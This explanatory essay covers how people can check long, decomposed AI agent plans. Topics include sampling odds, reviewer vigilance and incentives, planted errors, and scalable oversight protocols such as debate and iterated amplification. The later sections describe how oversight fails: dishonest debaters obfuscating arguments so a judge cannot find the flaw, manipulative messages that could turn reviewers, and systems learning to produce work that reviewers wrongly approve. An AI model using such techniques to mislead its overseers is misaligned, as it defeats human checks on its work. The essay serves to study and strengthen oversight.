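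Sometimes a closer look at the timing shows that an apparently circular dependency isn't circular. Rushby describes a computer network design in which synchronising the machines' clocks requires identifying the group's members, and identifying the members requires synchronised clocks. But each round of synchronisation depends only on the membership in the round before, and that membership depends on a still earlier round. A checker can therefore start from the first round and work forward.

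Rushby used a computer to confirm that one rule of this kind is sound, meaning that it never approves a system that fails. But the rule is incomplete, because some correct systems don't pass it. In *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, Maier proved that no circular rule that checks the parts separately can be both. If reviewers apply a sound rule of this kind to plans, they will have to reject some good ones or examine them whole.

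Lamport later came to doubt this approach and argued in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* that it is seldom useful. Someone who splits a proof still has to reason about every part, then find the right interfaces and prove that they fit. The extra work makes more sense when nobody can understand the whole system at once, which is the usual reason for splitting an AI agent's plan.

### Which line would have exposed the clinic's fault?

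In assume-guarantee terms, box 3 guarantees that the clinic can return to the old system at any time until day seven. It assumes that a readable backup will exist for that whole week. Box 1 guarantees only that a tested backup exists when it finishes. Whether a reviewer who reads only the top level can spot the difference depends on how much the interfaces include.

| What the interfaces include | What the reader can work out |
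|---|---|
| Titles only | Nothing about the backup |
| What each box needs and delivers | Box 1 delivers a backup and box 3 needs one, so they seem to match |
| The same, with how long each thing must last | Box 3 needs the backup until day seven, but no box promises to keep it |
| The same, with where things are and what each box changes | Box 4 erases the disk that holds the backup on day two |

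A strict reviewer could stop the plan as soon as she read that box 3 "needs a readable backup until day seven", because no box guarantees one. She wouldn't have to know about the wipe. To stop it, a reviewer who approves anything without a visible conflict would also need to know where the backup is and what box 4 erases.

Diagram methods have included simpler checks like this for decades. A data flow diagram shows what information passes between activities, and a modeller can expand any activity into a more detailed diagram. In the late 1970s, guides to the method introduced a rule that the levels must balance, meaning that whatever flows into or out of an activity on the upper diagram must also flow into or out of the diagram that expands it. If the steps in box 2 used a staff list that did not appear on the top level, a reviewer would find the omission by comparing arrows. She would not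 find the missing backup this way, because the backup leaves box 1 and enters box 3 on both levels, and data flow diagrams don't show how long anything lasts.

IDEF0, the standard that limits each diagram to six boxes, also has arrows for the resources an activity uses. A modeller could draw the spare disk as an arrow into both box 1 and box 4, which might well prompt a reviewer to ask about it. But IDEF0 also lets modellers leave an arrow out of the upper diagram to keep it readable. This is called tunnelling, and the arrow is marked with parentheses in the lower diagram. A modeller would be tempted to tunnel a resource as minor as a spare disk. Anyone who opened box 1 would then see from the parentheses that the upper diagram omits the disk, but a reviewer who read only the upper diagram would see no sign of it.

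### A proof with two million pieces

Some programming languages make the computer check that the interfaces fit. In Dafny, programmers can state what each piece of code requires, what it ensures and what it may change, and a verifier checks whether the code meets those statements. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write such statements. They built 300 programs by chaining together two to five functions, so that each function's output became the next one's input. Then they removed the statements and asked 13 models to restore them.

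The best model got 7% of the programs past the verifier with eight attempts at each, and most models stayed below 2%. The success rate on earlier tests with single functions was above 58%. Those tests removed different information and needed fewer annotations, so the gap probably overstates how hard it is to join functions. But the largest group of failures, 39%, involved fragile interfaces, in which one small omission can break everything later in the chain. For example, a function might guarantee a result of at least zero when the next function requires a result above zero. "Delivers a backup" is weak in the same way if the next box requires a backup that lasts a week. Dafny's verifier would reject the mismatch, but a human reader could easily miss it.

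AI agents have since become far better at this. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it in 24 days in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the Lean version has 43.1 million lines, containing 2.05 million declarations such as definitions and theorems.

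Nobody has to read all those lines to trust the logic. A theorem's statement in Lean gives its exact conditions and conclusion. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks every logical step, rejects any later proof that uses the theorem without meeting those conditions. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, people and agents can rely on its statement without checking its proof again, which makes this the clearest case in which checking every part shows that the whole is right.

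The work also exposed errors in the human articles. Axiom reports misprints, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses, where an author omits a condition that a theorem needs. Such a theorem has an incomplete interface, and a mathematician who trusts it may apply it where it doesn't hold. Most of the problems were minor, but Axiom had to make 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial was for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a published argument was flawed and Axiom proved the result another way. The Tsinghua team, working on part of the same classification, found that two classic texts used conflicting definitions. Each text could be correct under its own definition, so this was a cross-part error in the literature.

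The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its final statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presents a Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups without its proof. The statement takes only a few lines, but it depends on definitions of every family of groups in the classification and of the 26 groups that belong to no family. A mathematician has to compare these definitions with the literature. If someone had accidentally defined "simple group" so strictly that no group qualified, the kernel would still accept a proof of the theorem, even though the theorem would apply to no groups.

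Van Doorn left out the proofs by using an axiom called "omitted", which Lean accepts as a proof of any statement. This is harmless in a file that openly contains no proofs, but in a file of two million declarations, a reader could mistake a missing proof for a finished one. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and a careful reader checks that list as well as the definitions.

Good references make it easier to compare a formalization with its source. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a later release based on a reference work of about 7,500 pages, links every Lean declaration to the matching passage in the original. Han reports that the Tsinghua team's system stops when it reaches something doubtful and refers the question to a person.

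A plan's goal corresponds to the final statement in a proof. If the manager asks only for the new software to be running with every record loaded, the clinic's plan meets that goal on day zero, and a correct proof would confirm it. The proof would reveal the missing backup only if she also required the clinic to be able to go back to the old software for a week.

### Effects that nobody wrote down

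One objection is that plans, unlike theorems, can have side effects. Installing software on the clinic's server might slow down the phones if both use the same network. This effect would be missing from every interface if nobody had thought of it. The shared cable route at Browns Ferry was a problem of this kind.

*Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, a paper on an artificial reasoning system, explains why interference between sub-plans can be hard to rule out. A planner that joins two sub-plans has to make sure they don't interfere. But once it uses general knowledge about the world, there may be no procedure that always finishes and correctly decides whether one sub-plan threatens another. A planner that had to rule out every threat first might never produce a plan. It therefore has to assume there are no threats until it finds a reason to conclude otherwise, and a reviewer has to do the same.

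Accurate interfaces can also go out of date. Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, describe AI pilots in a combat simulation. A pilot counts the aircraft on each side, finds that the enemy has more, and chooses a defensive attack. When an enemy plane flees, the sides become equal and the pilot should switch to an offensive attack, but it still has the old count in memory and continues the defensive one. The designers could write rules to catch such cases, but these would have to cover interactions between many sub-tasks at different levels. Wray and Laird consider this approach tedious, costly and often incomplete, and point out that it undermines the benefit of dividing the task.

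They prefer to have the system itself track what each sub-task depends on, so that it can drop work that no longer has a basis. Reviewers could similarly record the assumptions behind each approval. The clinic would then know which approvals to reopen if the supplier extended the trial period from seven days to fourteen.

The best reply to the objection is to restrict what a sub-task can change, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent remembering to list every effect. Dafny's verifier rejects code that might change something outside its declared list, and a clinic can do something similar with computer permissions. If the interface for box 4 doesn't mention the spare disk, the agent carrying out box 4 gets no access to it, and an undeclared wipe fails with an error instead of destroying the backup. If the interface does mention the disk, the top-level reviewer can check whether the backup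 is on it.

Permissions work for files, accounts and payments. They offer less protection against a slow phone line or a confused receptionist, because steps that the clinic has every reason to allow can cause these problems. A flat plan has this weakness too, since none of its sixteen steps mentions the phones. Splitting the plan makes it worse only if someone who read all the steps would have worked out the effect. An experienced technician who saw the whole plan might remember that the server and the phones share a network. If the clinic gives her only the backup box, she won't know that anyone is installing software on that server.

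## How much does a reviewer catch by inspecting only some sub-tasks?

A reviewer may not have time to read every step, or even every interface. Suppose the clinic's manager can read only four of the plan's sixteen steps and picks them at random. If one step contains a local error, such as the swapped day and month in step 2.2, there is a 25% chance that she reads that step. If she recognises the error 80% of the time when she reads it, her chance of catching it is 25% × 80%, or 20%.

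Her chance is much lower if the fault shows only when she reads two particular steps. Her four steps contain 6 of the plan's 120 pairs, so both steps are in her sample 5% of the time. With the same 80% chance of recognising the conflict, she catches it 4% of the time. The clinic's actual fault involves three steps, and her sample contains only 4 of the plan's 560 groups of three, so with the same 80% chance she would catch it about once in 175 reviews.

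### How quickly the odds fall

In general, suppose a reviewer inspects *m* of a plan's *n* steps and has a chance *d* of recognising a fault when all the relevant steps are in front of her. Her chances of catching it are:

- *d* × *m*/*n* for a fault in one step
- *d* × *m*(*m* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1) for a fault across two steps

In a long plan, the second formula is very close to *d* × (*m*/*n*)². If she inspects half as many sub-tasks, her chance of catching a local error halves, but her chance of catching a two-step fault falls to about a quarter of what it was, and a three-step fault to about an eighth. In a plan as short as the clinic's, the drops for two-step and three-step faults are steeper.

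| Steps read, out of 16 | Fault in one step | Fault across two steps | Fault across three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| 12 | 60% | 44% | 31% |
| 16 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last row overestimates how much the reviewer catches, because people in the experiments on delocalised defects often missed such faults even with all the code available.

A clean sample should reassure the manager very little. If she initially put the chance that the plan contained one local error at 50%, finding four clean steps should lower her estimate to about 44%. For a two-step fault, the same finding should lower it only to 49%.

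Random samples are more useful for judging the agent than for judging one plan. If the manager read four random steps from each of 100 plans and found eight local errors, she could estimate that about 2% of steps contain an error she would recognise, and about 2.5% contain any local error. That might help her decide whether to keep using the agent, but any errors in the 1,200 steps she didn't read would remain.

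### Following the spare disk

Reading one whole box instead of four scattered steps would not improve the manager's average odds of catching a fault, since any four steps contain six pairs. It would help only if related steps happened to be in the same box, but the fault in the clinic's plan spans three boxes.

She does much better if she follows dependencies. Suppose she picks one step at random, then looks for other steps that mention the same things. If she starts with step 4.2, which wipes the spare disk, a search for "spare disk" leads her to step 1.3. That step also mentions the backup, which leads her to steps 1.4 and 3.4. No other steps mention the disk or the backup, so she reads all four if she starts with any one of them, which happens 25% of the time. With her 80% chance of recognising the conflict, she catches it 20% of the time. She is 35 times as likely to catch it as before,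 without reading any more.

This works only if the plan's wording reveals the connections. If the agent had written "tidy up storage" for step 4.2, a search for the disk would have missed it. Steps with many connections would also turn up in her sample more often, so she should use only the random starting steps to estimate the agent's error rate. All of these odds assume that nobody who wants a fault to go unnoticed can influence which steps she reads.

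A reviewer can also catch more local errors by making an informed choice about where to look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how much time AI saves once people have checked its work, includes a test in which one AI model reviewed financial briefs that other AI had drafted. The researchers had put errors into the drafts, and the reviewer could look up lines in the companies' accounts. With a single look-up, it chose the line with the error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. The test involved no human reviewers.

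### When every step gets a verdict

With enough reviewers, the clinic could have somebody judge every step and apply the weakest-link rule, but reviewers also reject steps that are fine. Suppose a plan has 20 sound steps and reviewers wrongly reject each one 5% of the time. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the rule would reject nearly two-thirds of good plans. To let 90% of them through, reviewers would have to reject only about one sound step in 200. For plans of 1,024 steps, they would have to reject only about one in 10,000.

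The clinic could loosen the rule and accept a plan despite one or two objections. The next table compares a sound plan with one that has a single faulty step, which reviewers reject 80% of the time.

| Objections allowed | Sound plans accepted | Faulty plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 8% |
| One | 74% | 45% |
| Two | 92% | 79% |

Allowing one objection doubles the share of sound plans that pass, but it also lets through almost six times as many faulty ones. The reviewer usually objects to the real fault, but a single objection is no longer enough to reject the plan.

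Looking into each objection makes more sense than counting them. Suppose a second reviewer, with the same error rates, rechecks every rejected step, and the clinic rejects a plan only if both reviewers object to the same step. It would then accept 95% of sound plans and 34% of faulty ones, and both figures are better than those from allowing one objection. The strict rule still lets through far fewer faulty plans, so the clinic might prefer it for steps that nobody can undo, such as wiping a disk.

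### Do reviewers miss the same things?

These calculations assume independence, meaning that one reviewer missing a fault doesn't make another more likely to miss it. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of faults would together miss only 4%. But suppose neither would notice 15% of faults, perhaps because they had the same training. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but together they miss just over 15%. Adding reviewers with the same training could not bring that below 15%.

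Shared mistakes have the opposite effect on sound plans. If one confusing phrase leads reviewers to reject several sound steps in the same plan, the false rejections are concentrated in fewer plans, and more than 36% of sound plans pass. To work out how well its procedure performs, the clinic therefore needs to know both each reviewer's error rate and how often reviewers make the same mistakes.

Cross-part errors are an extreme case, because a second technician checking box 1 would lack the same facts as the first and would approve it too.

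### Rare errors are easier to miss

The 80% chance of recognising a fault was also an assumption, and it may be too high if faults are rare. Psychologists have found that people searching pictures miss more targets when few pictures contain one, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. In Fleck and Mitroff's 2007 study, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 20 people looked for tools among toys, birds and other objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

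In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of the hospital's radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session.

| Search | Missed when half the cases had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
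|---|---|---|
| Baggage-like pictures (Wolfe and colleagues) | 7% | 30% |
| Tools, answers final (Fleck and Mitroff) | 10% | 31% |
| Tools, answers correctable (Fleck and Mitroff) | 4% | 10% |
| Mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | 12% | 30% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often notice a rare target just after they have pressed the wrong key. Their participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, and the habit of answering "no" was hard to interrupt. A person who clicks through an AI agent's approval requests may make the same mistake, and an undo button would help unless the agent had already done something irreversible, such as wiping the disk. Such slips are less likely to explain mistakes in slow work. Fleck and Mitroff also cited a 2003 laboratory study in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers of medical images detected disease.

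Hasty keypresses don't explain the mammogram result as easily. Radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during normal screening, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. Those seven were therefore visible to specialists who expected to see some cancers. But the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary prevalence alone.

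Researchers still disagree about what changes in the searcher when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before they reported one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Small studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right, which reviewers of agents' plans seldom do. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start to count borderline cases as targets when targets are rare.

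Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a simpler explanation. They interrupted 60 people during a search to ask whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. If they are right, breaks and shorter sessions should help. If people instead demand too much evidence before reporting a target, changing what reviewers expect to find might work better.

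A particular kind of error can also be much rarer than errors in general. A reviewer might see a wrong date every week but a prematurely deleted backup only once in her career. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, when an item was present, players found it 92% of the time if it was a kind that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of the time if it was a kind that appeared in less than 0.15%.

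Reading a plan differs from searching a picture, and there is less evidence about people who check agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants reviewed work with silent defects, which produce no visible sign of failure. They resolved 12 of 24 defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a failure makes people more careful only briefly. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* also checked less when it expected few errors. It made about seven fewer look-ups per draft when told that 3% of figures were wrong, although the true rate was 30%.

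The clinic manager's alertness matters less than how many steps she reads. Evans and colleagues measured fault recognition rates of 70% and 88%. If she read four steps, moving from the lower rate to the higher would raise her chance of catching a local error from 17.5% to 22%. Reading eight steps instead of four would double her chance.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive

How carefully reviewers check also depends on how they are paid. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton argue that employers must pay more to keep people vigilant as AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalize the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An employer can't see how carefully a reviewer checks, so it pays her based on whether the final work is correct. When the AI is nearly always right, she can approve everything and still collect nearly all the money.

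Suppose careful checking costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort per step and catches 80% of errors. If the AI makes an error with probability *p*, checking raises the chance that the step ends up correct by 0.8*p*. If the reviewer is paid *R* for each correct step, checking is worthwhile only when 0.8*pR* is at least $2. The payment must therefore be at least $25 per step when the AI errs 10% of the time, $250 at 1% and $2,500 at 0.1%.

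More elaborate schemes can slow this growth but not stop it. Yin, Su and Li prove that if payments depend only on whether the final work is correct, and reviewers value each extra dollar equally, the cost must grow at least in proportion to log(1/*p*). If the error rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum in their formula would at least triple, while simple payments per correct step would rise a hundredfold.

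The proof does not cover a bounty for each real error found, because such a bounty depends on whether the AI made a mistake and not just on the final result. At an error rate of 0.1%, a $2,500 bounty would cost an average of just $2 per step. But a diligent reviewer would collect it only once in 1,250 steps, and few people would work on those terms.

The model assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails. But *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found, as its title indicates, that people miss fewer rare targets when they are motivated by the task itself. Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between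 targets than when all rewards were equal, although rarity still had a larger effect than reward.

Wharton also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to concentrate. A hierarchy could help if each box showed how often the agent had erred in similar work, but this record would probably miss errors between boxes.

### Planting errors on purpose

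An employer can also plant errors for reviewers to find. Yin, Su and Li propose making the AI's output wrong in a small, random share of tasks and paying the reviewer a bonus for each of these errors they correct. In the earlier example, if 5% of steps contained a planted error, a $50 bonus would make checking worthwhile however rarely the AI failed by itself. The average cost would be $2 per step, and someone would also have to plant the errors. The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise a planted error without checking the work. Yin, Su and Li tested it in simulations that assumed how people respond to pay, so we don't yet know how real reviewers would behave.

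A clinic could also plant errors to measure its reviewers' detection rate instead of assuming it is 80%. If a reviewer finds 24 of 30 planted errors, her detection rate is probably between 61% and 92%. If she also finds eight real errors, a reasonable guess is that there were ten and two remain. This works only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If a clinic planted only wrong dates, for example, it would not learn how often its reviewers notice a missing backup.

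The mammogram study shows why the planted cases also need to be rare. A test in which half the cases had cancer would have suggested that radiologists miss 12% of cancers, but they missed 30% in ordinary work. Keeping planted errors rare makes testing slow, however. If a clinic planted an error in 1% of steps, its reviewers would have to read about 3,000 steps to encounter 30 planted errors.

Airports already use this method. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues describe one such system in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). It inserts images of guns and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain.

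Becker and colleagues also tested whether planted targets make people better at finding real ones. In their experiments, students looked for rare letters among similar shapes, and planted targets with feedback helped them find more. In one version, students looked for both T and O, but all the planted targets were the same letter. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers had planted more often. Planting errors only within individual parts of a plan may therefore do little to help reviewers find conflicts between parts, so the planted errors would need to include such conflicts.

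A second reader may be as useful as inserted test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity, the share of targets people find, compared with having two people screen each image. But Becker and colleagues note that the evidence is mixed on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. It might not if the rarity of targets makes both readers reluctant to report anything.

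### Experts who can only rule things out

Some work is too broad for any one reviewer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to measure an AI system's accuracy when each expert knows only one field. For example, a cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure that it isn't a heart disease.

The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different field. For every question, the researchers pick one option at random and ask the expert in that field whether it is correct. If she says yes, they know the answer. If she says no, they know only that one option is wrong, and they check whether the AI chose it. With four options, a wrong answer from the AI has a one-in-three chance of being the option that the expert ruled out. If the AI chose the ruled-out option in 5% of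 such cases, it was probably wrong in about 15%, so its accuracy is about 85%. In general, if there are *K* options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in a share *q* of cases, the estimate is

accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

The estimate is correct on average, but each "no" gives less information than a full answer. To be as precise as a test with known answers, the method needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many questions, where *K* is the number of answer options and *A* is the AI's accuracy. With four options and 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 times as many. One of the tests used Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, which the AI classified correctly about a fifth of the time. With 16 options and that accuracy, the method needs roughly 70 times as many questions. Adding even a few full answers makes the estimate steadier.

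Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama generated the experts' replies in these tests from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the tests show that the statistics work but not that experts reliably know what lies outside their field. The method also measures accuracy over many questions and can't confirm that a particular answer is right, since an AI that avoids the one ruled-out option may still have chosen another wrong one.

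The researchers suggest using the idea for debugging, where engineers could each confirm that a fault did not come from their own component. This would narrow the search if the fault lay in one component. In the clinic's case, all four specialists could honestly rule out their own boxes. If the manager already knew that the backup had disappeared, she would know from their answers to look at how the boxes fit together. But before the switch, when she could still prevent the problem, the same answers would look like unanimous approval.

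## How do decomposed oversight protocols divide the checking?

One person could read all sixteen steps of the clinic's plan, but AI safety researchers have designed protocols for work that nobody could check alone, because it is too long or because the AI knows more about the subject than its reviewers. These protocols differ in what the human reviewer sees, who chooses that material, and how a verdict on one piece affects the verdict on the whole.

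Researchers designed most decomposed oversight protocols for training AI systems rather than for approving a single plan. People judge small parts of the large amount of work a system produces, and training adjusts the system to get better verdicts. An occasional wrong verdict does little harm, but a mistake that reviewers make consistently does much more because the system learns to produce the work they wrongly approve.

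### Passing questions down a tree

Factored cognition means breaking difficult reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. The idea grew out of work by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and the non-profit Ought ran experiments on it. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, gives the example of someone who knows no physics and has 15 minutes to answer a question about field theory. She can send sub-questions to 100 assistants, each of whom has 15 minutes and can consult 100 other assistants. The assistants work about 2,500 hours in total, but nobody works for more than 15 minutes. It is an open question whether such a group could solve every problem that an expert could.

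Each person in the tree sees one question and the answers to the sub-questions she sent out. She combines these into one answer and passes it up to whoever asked. She does more than count approvals, but she learns only what she thinks to ask. If the clinic's manager asks an assistant whether the plan makes a backup, the assistant will truthfully say yes. To find the fault, someone has to ask whether the backup will still exist on day five.

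A tree of thousands of people would be too expensive to run for every question. Iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI this way, needs only a few people. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of an AI model. A new model then learns to give the same answers without help, and copies of it become the assistants for the next round. Each round in effect adds a level to the tree, because the assistants have learned to imitate a person who had assistants, but the person still handles one question at a time.

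### Building helpers to evaluate the work

In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, people rate examples of an AI system's work, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system trains to score well with that model. When the work is too hard for people to rate unaided, recursive reward modelling gives them AI helpers already trained in the same way on easier evaluation tasks. For example, someone judging a computer chip design might have one helper that estimates how hot the chip will run and another that looks for security flaws.

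The human gives a single rating of the whole result, relying on the helpers' reports. The helpers divide the checking by type of question rather than by part of the plan, which could help catch errors that span several parts. For example, a helper that tests whether the clinic could recover from a failure on each of the first seven days would have to look at all four boxes. But somebody has to think of building that helper, just as somebody has to think of the right sub-question in factored cognition. The proposal also assumes that work is easier to evaluate than to produce, and that each helper's task is easier than the task it helps with.

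### Letting an opponent pick the branch

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in the same year. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and each is trained to win. If the argument is long, one debater divides its main claim into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to dispute as false. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check.

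*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate might check a large change to a program. The opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function line by line, and the opponent objects to a line that uses shared code. The author cites the documentation for that code, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the live system runs.

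The verdict on one small claim settles the whole debate. If the plan has four branches at each level, an opponent who knows where the fault is can lead the judge to the one faulty step among 1,024 in five choices. Relying on a single claim would be reckless if the judge had picked it at random. The judge leaves the rest of the plan unread because the opponent, who wants to win, found nothing worse in it.

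Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power could use debate to settle problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone, provided that both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that even the AI might be unable to write out the full argument, because a version that a human could follow can be vastly longer than the AI's own computation. Debate therefore explores a single path down the tree of arguments, and the judge never needs to see the whole tree.

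Following the plan down to a single claim would miss the clinic's fault, since every step is fine by itself. Barnes and Christiano found this problem in *Debate update* (2020), when people played both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a misleading impression, and the honest debater had to choose just one to dispute. They fixed this by adding a question to every round about which answer the claims support when taken together. In the clinic's case, an opponent could accept all four boxes but dispute that they let the clinic return to its old system on day five, then show the judge steps 1.3, 3.4 and 4.2 side by side.

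| Protocol | What a human sees | Who chose it | What happens to the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored cognition | One question and the answers to its sub-questions | The person who asked the question, and the human who wrote the sub-questions | It becomes part of the answer one level up |
| Iterated amplification | The same, with AI models as assistants | The training procedure, and the human who wrote the sub-questions | A new model learns to imitate it |
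| Recursive reward modelling | The result and the helpers' reports | Whoever decided which helpers to build | It trains the model that scores the AI's work |
| Debate | The disputed claim and the arguments that led to it | The opposing AI | It decides who wins the whole debate |

### How much should the reviewer see?

A reviewer who sees only a small part of the work may not understand it, but one who sees a lot of it may be easier to manipulate. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, noticed that discussions of Christiano's scheme mixed up two kinds of reviewer. A reviewer with a broad view, which Saunders calls high bandwidth, has between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever she likes. A reviewer with a narrow view can receive only messages from a fixed, limited set. She can pass other material to her assistants but can't read it herself.

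Limiting what each reviewer sees is a security measure. A message such as a threat or a misleading philosophical argument might turn almost anyone who read it against the project. In a very large tree, someone would eventually come across such a message and could pass it on. If the set of possible messages is small enough, researchers can test the reviewer's responses to them in advance. Christiano speculated that a set of 10<sup>8</sup> messages would probably be safe and a set of 10<sup>30</sup> probably would not.

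These limits are so tight that a reviewer at the safe end of Christiano's range couldn't read all of step 4.2 of the clinic's plan, "On day two, wipe the spare disk". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>8</sup> possible two-word phrases and 10<sup>28</sup> possible seven-word phrases like this one.

Saunders points out that, with so few possible messages, a table listing the right response to each could replace the reviewer. The review then makes no use of anything she knows but can't put into explicit rules. A technician who reads the whole migration plan might feel uneasy about erasing any disk in the first week, but she would have no reason to if she saw only two words at a time. To use narrow views, people would first have to make their own reasoning explicit for every kind of task they want to delegate.

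The choice between broad and narrow views affects how much confidence iterated amplification deserves. People find the version with broad views plausible because it resembles a group of sensible colleagues, but Christiano thought the version with narrow views was most likely to stay secure. Saunders warns against combining the arguments for the two versions as if they supported one scheme. Broad views might still work for limited tasks over a limited time.

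Reviewers who see only a small part of the material may do better when an opponent guides where they look. Christiano tried a game in which two debaters describe a picture to a judge who can't see it. One debater says the picture shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears, then supports that with claims about lines and angles. At the end, the judge may look at a single pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily.

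### When nobody can find the wrong step

An opponent can lead the judge to a flaw only if the opponent can find it. In trials with physics questions, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could locate the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no solution.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factors. At least one of these claims must be false, but the opponent can only guess which. The dishonest debater then divides the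 chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the process repeats until they reach a claim that a human can check. That claim is almost certainly true, so the dishonest debater wins.

The opponent can object that one of the claims must be wrong even though it can't say which. But a dishonest opponent can make the same objection to an honest argument. In both cases, every step the judge checks is correct, while the opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere in the long argument. Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell the two situations apart without checking nearly every step.

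They did not think the prime-number example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one therefore proves little. They worried more about the physics arguments, because an expert may distrust an argument based on intuition gained from solving many similar problems, which is hard to justify to a judge. Honest arguments also became unwieldy. Two had around 30 claims each before the debaters had expanded even half of the tree, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

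In debate, an opponent who doesn't know where the flaw is does no better than a reviewer who samples at random. Iterated amplification has an equivalent problem. Someone may split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree can look just like a good one until someone expands all of it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust a long argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument must be short enough for those checks to work, or robust enough that a single mistake wouldn't overturn it.

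The clinic's fault is not obfuscated, because an opponent who has read the plan can point to the three steps. Ordinary plans probably contain many such faults. Obfuscation is a bigger threat when the AI's case for a plan depends on a long chain of forecasts or calculations and an expert can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find where the reasoning fails.

### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

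Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the opponent does not have to locate the flaw. The prover is the AI that defends an answer. The estimator is the other AI, and its only job is to say how likely each claim is to be true. A round works as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim was too high, too low or about right, then divides the claim into a few sub-claims.
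2. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover gains or loses points, depending on whether the new probabilities bear out what it said about the earlier one.
4. The prover picks the sub-claim for the next round.

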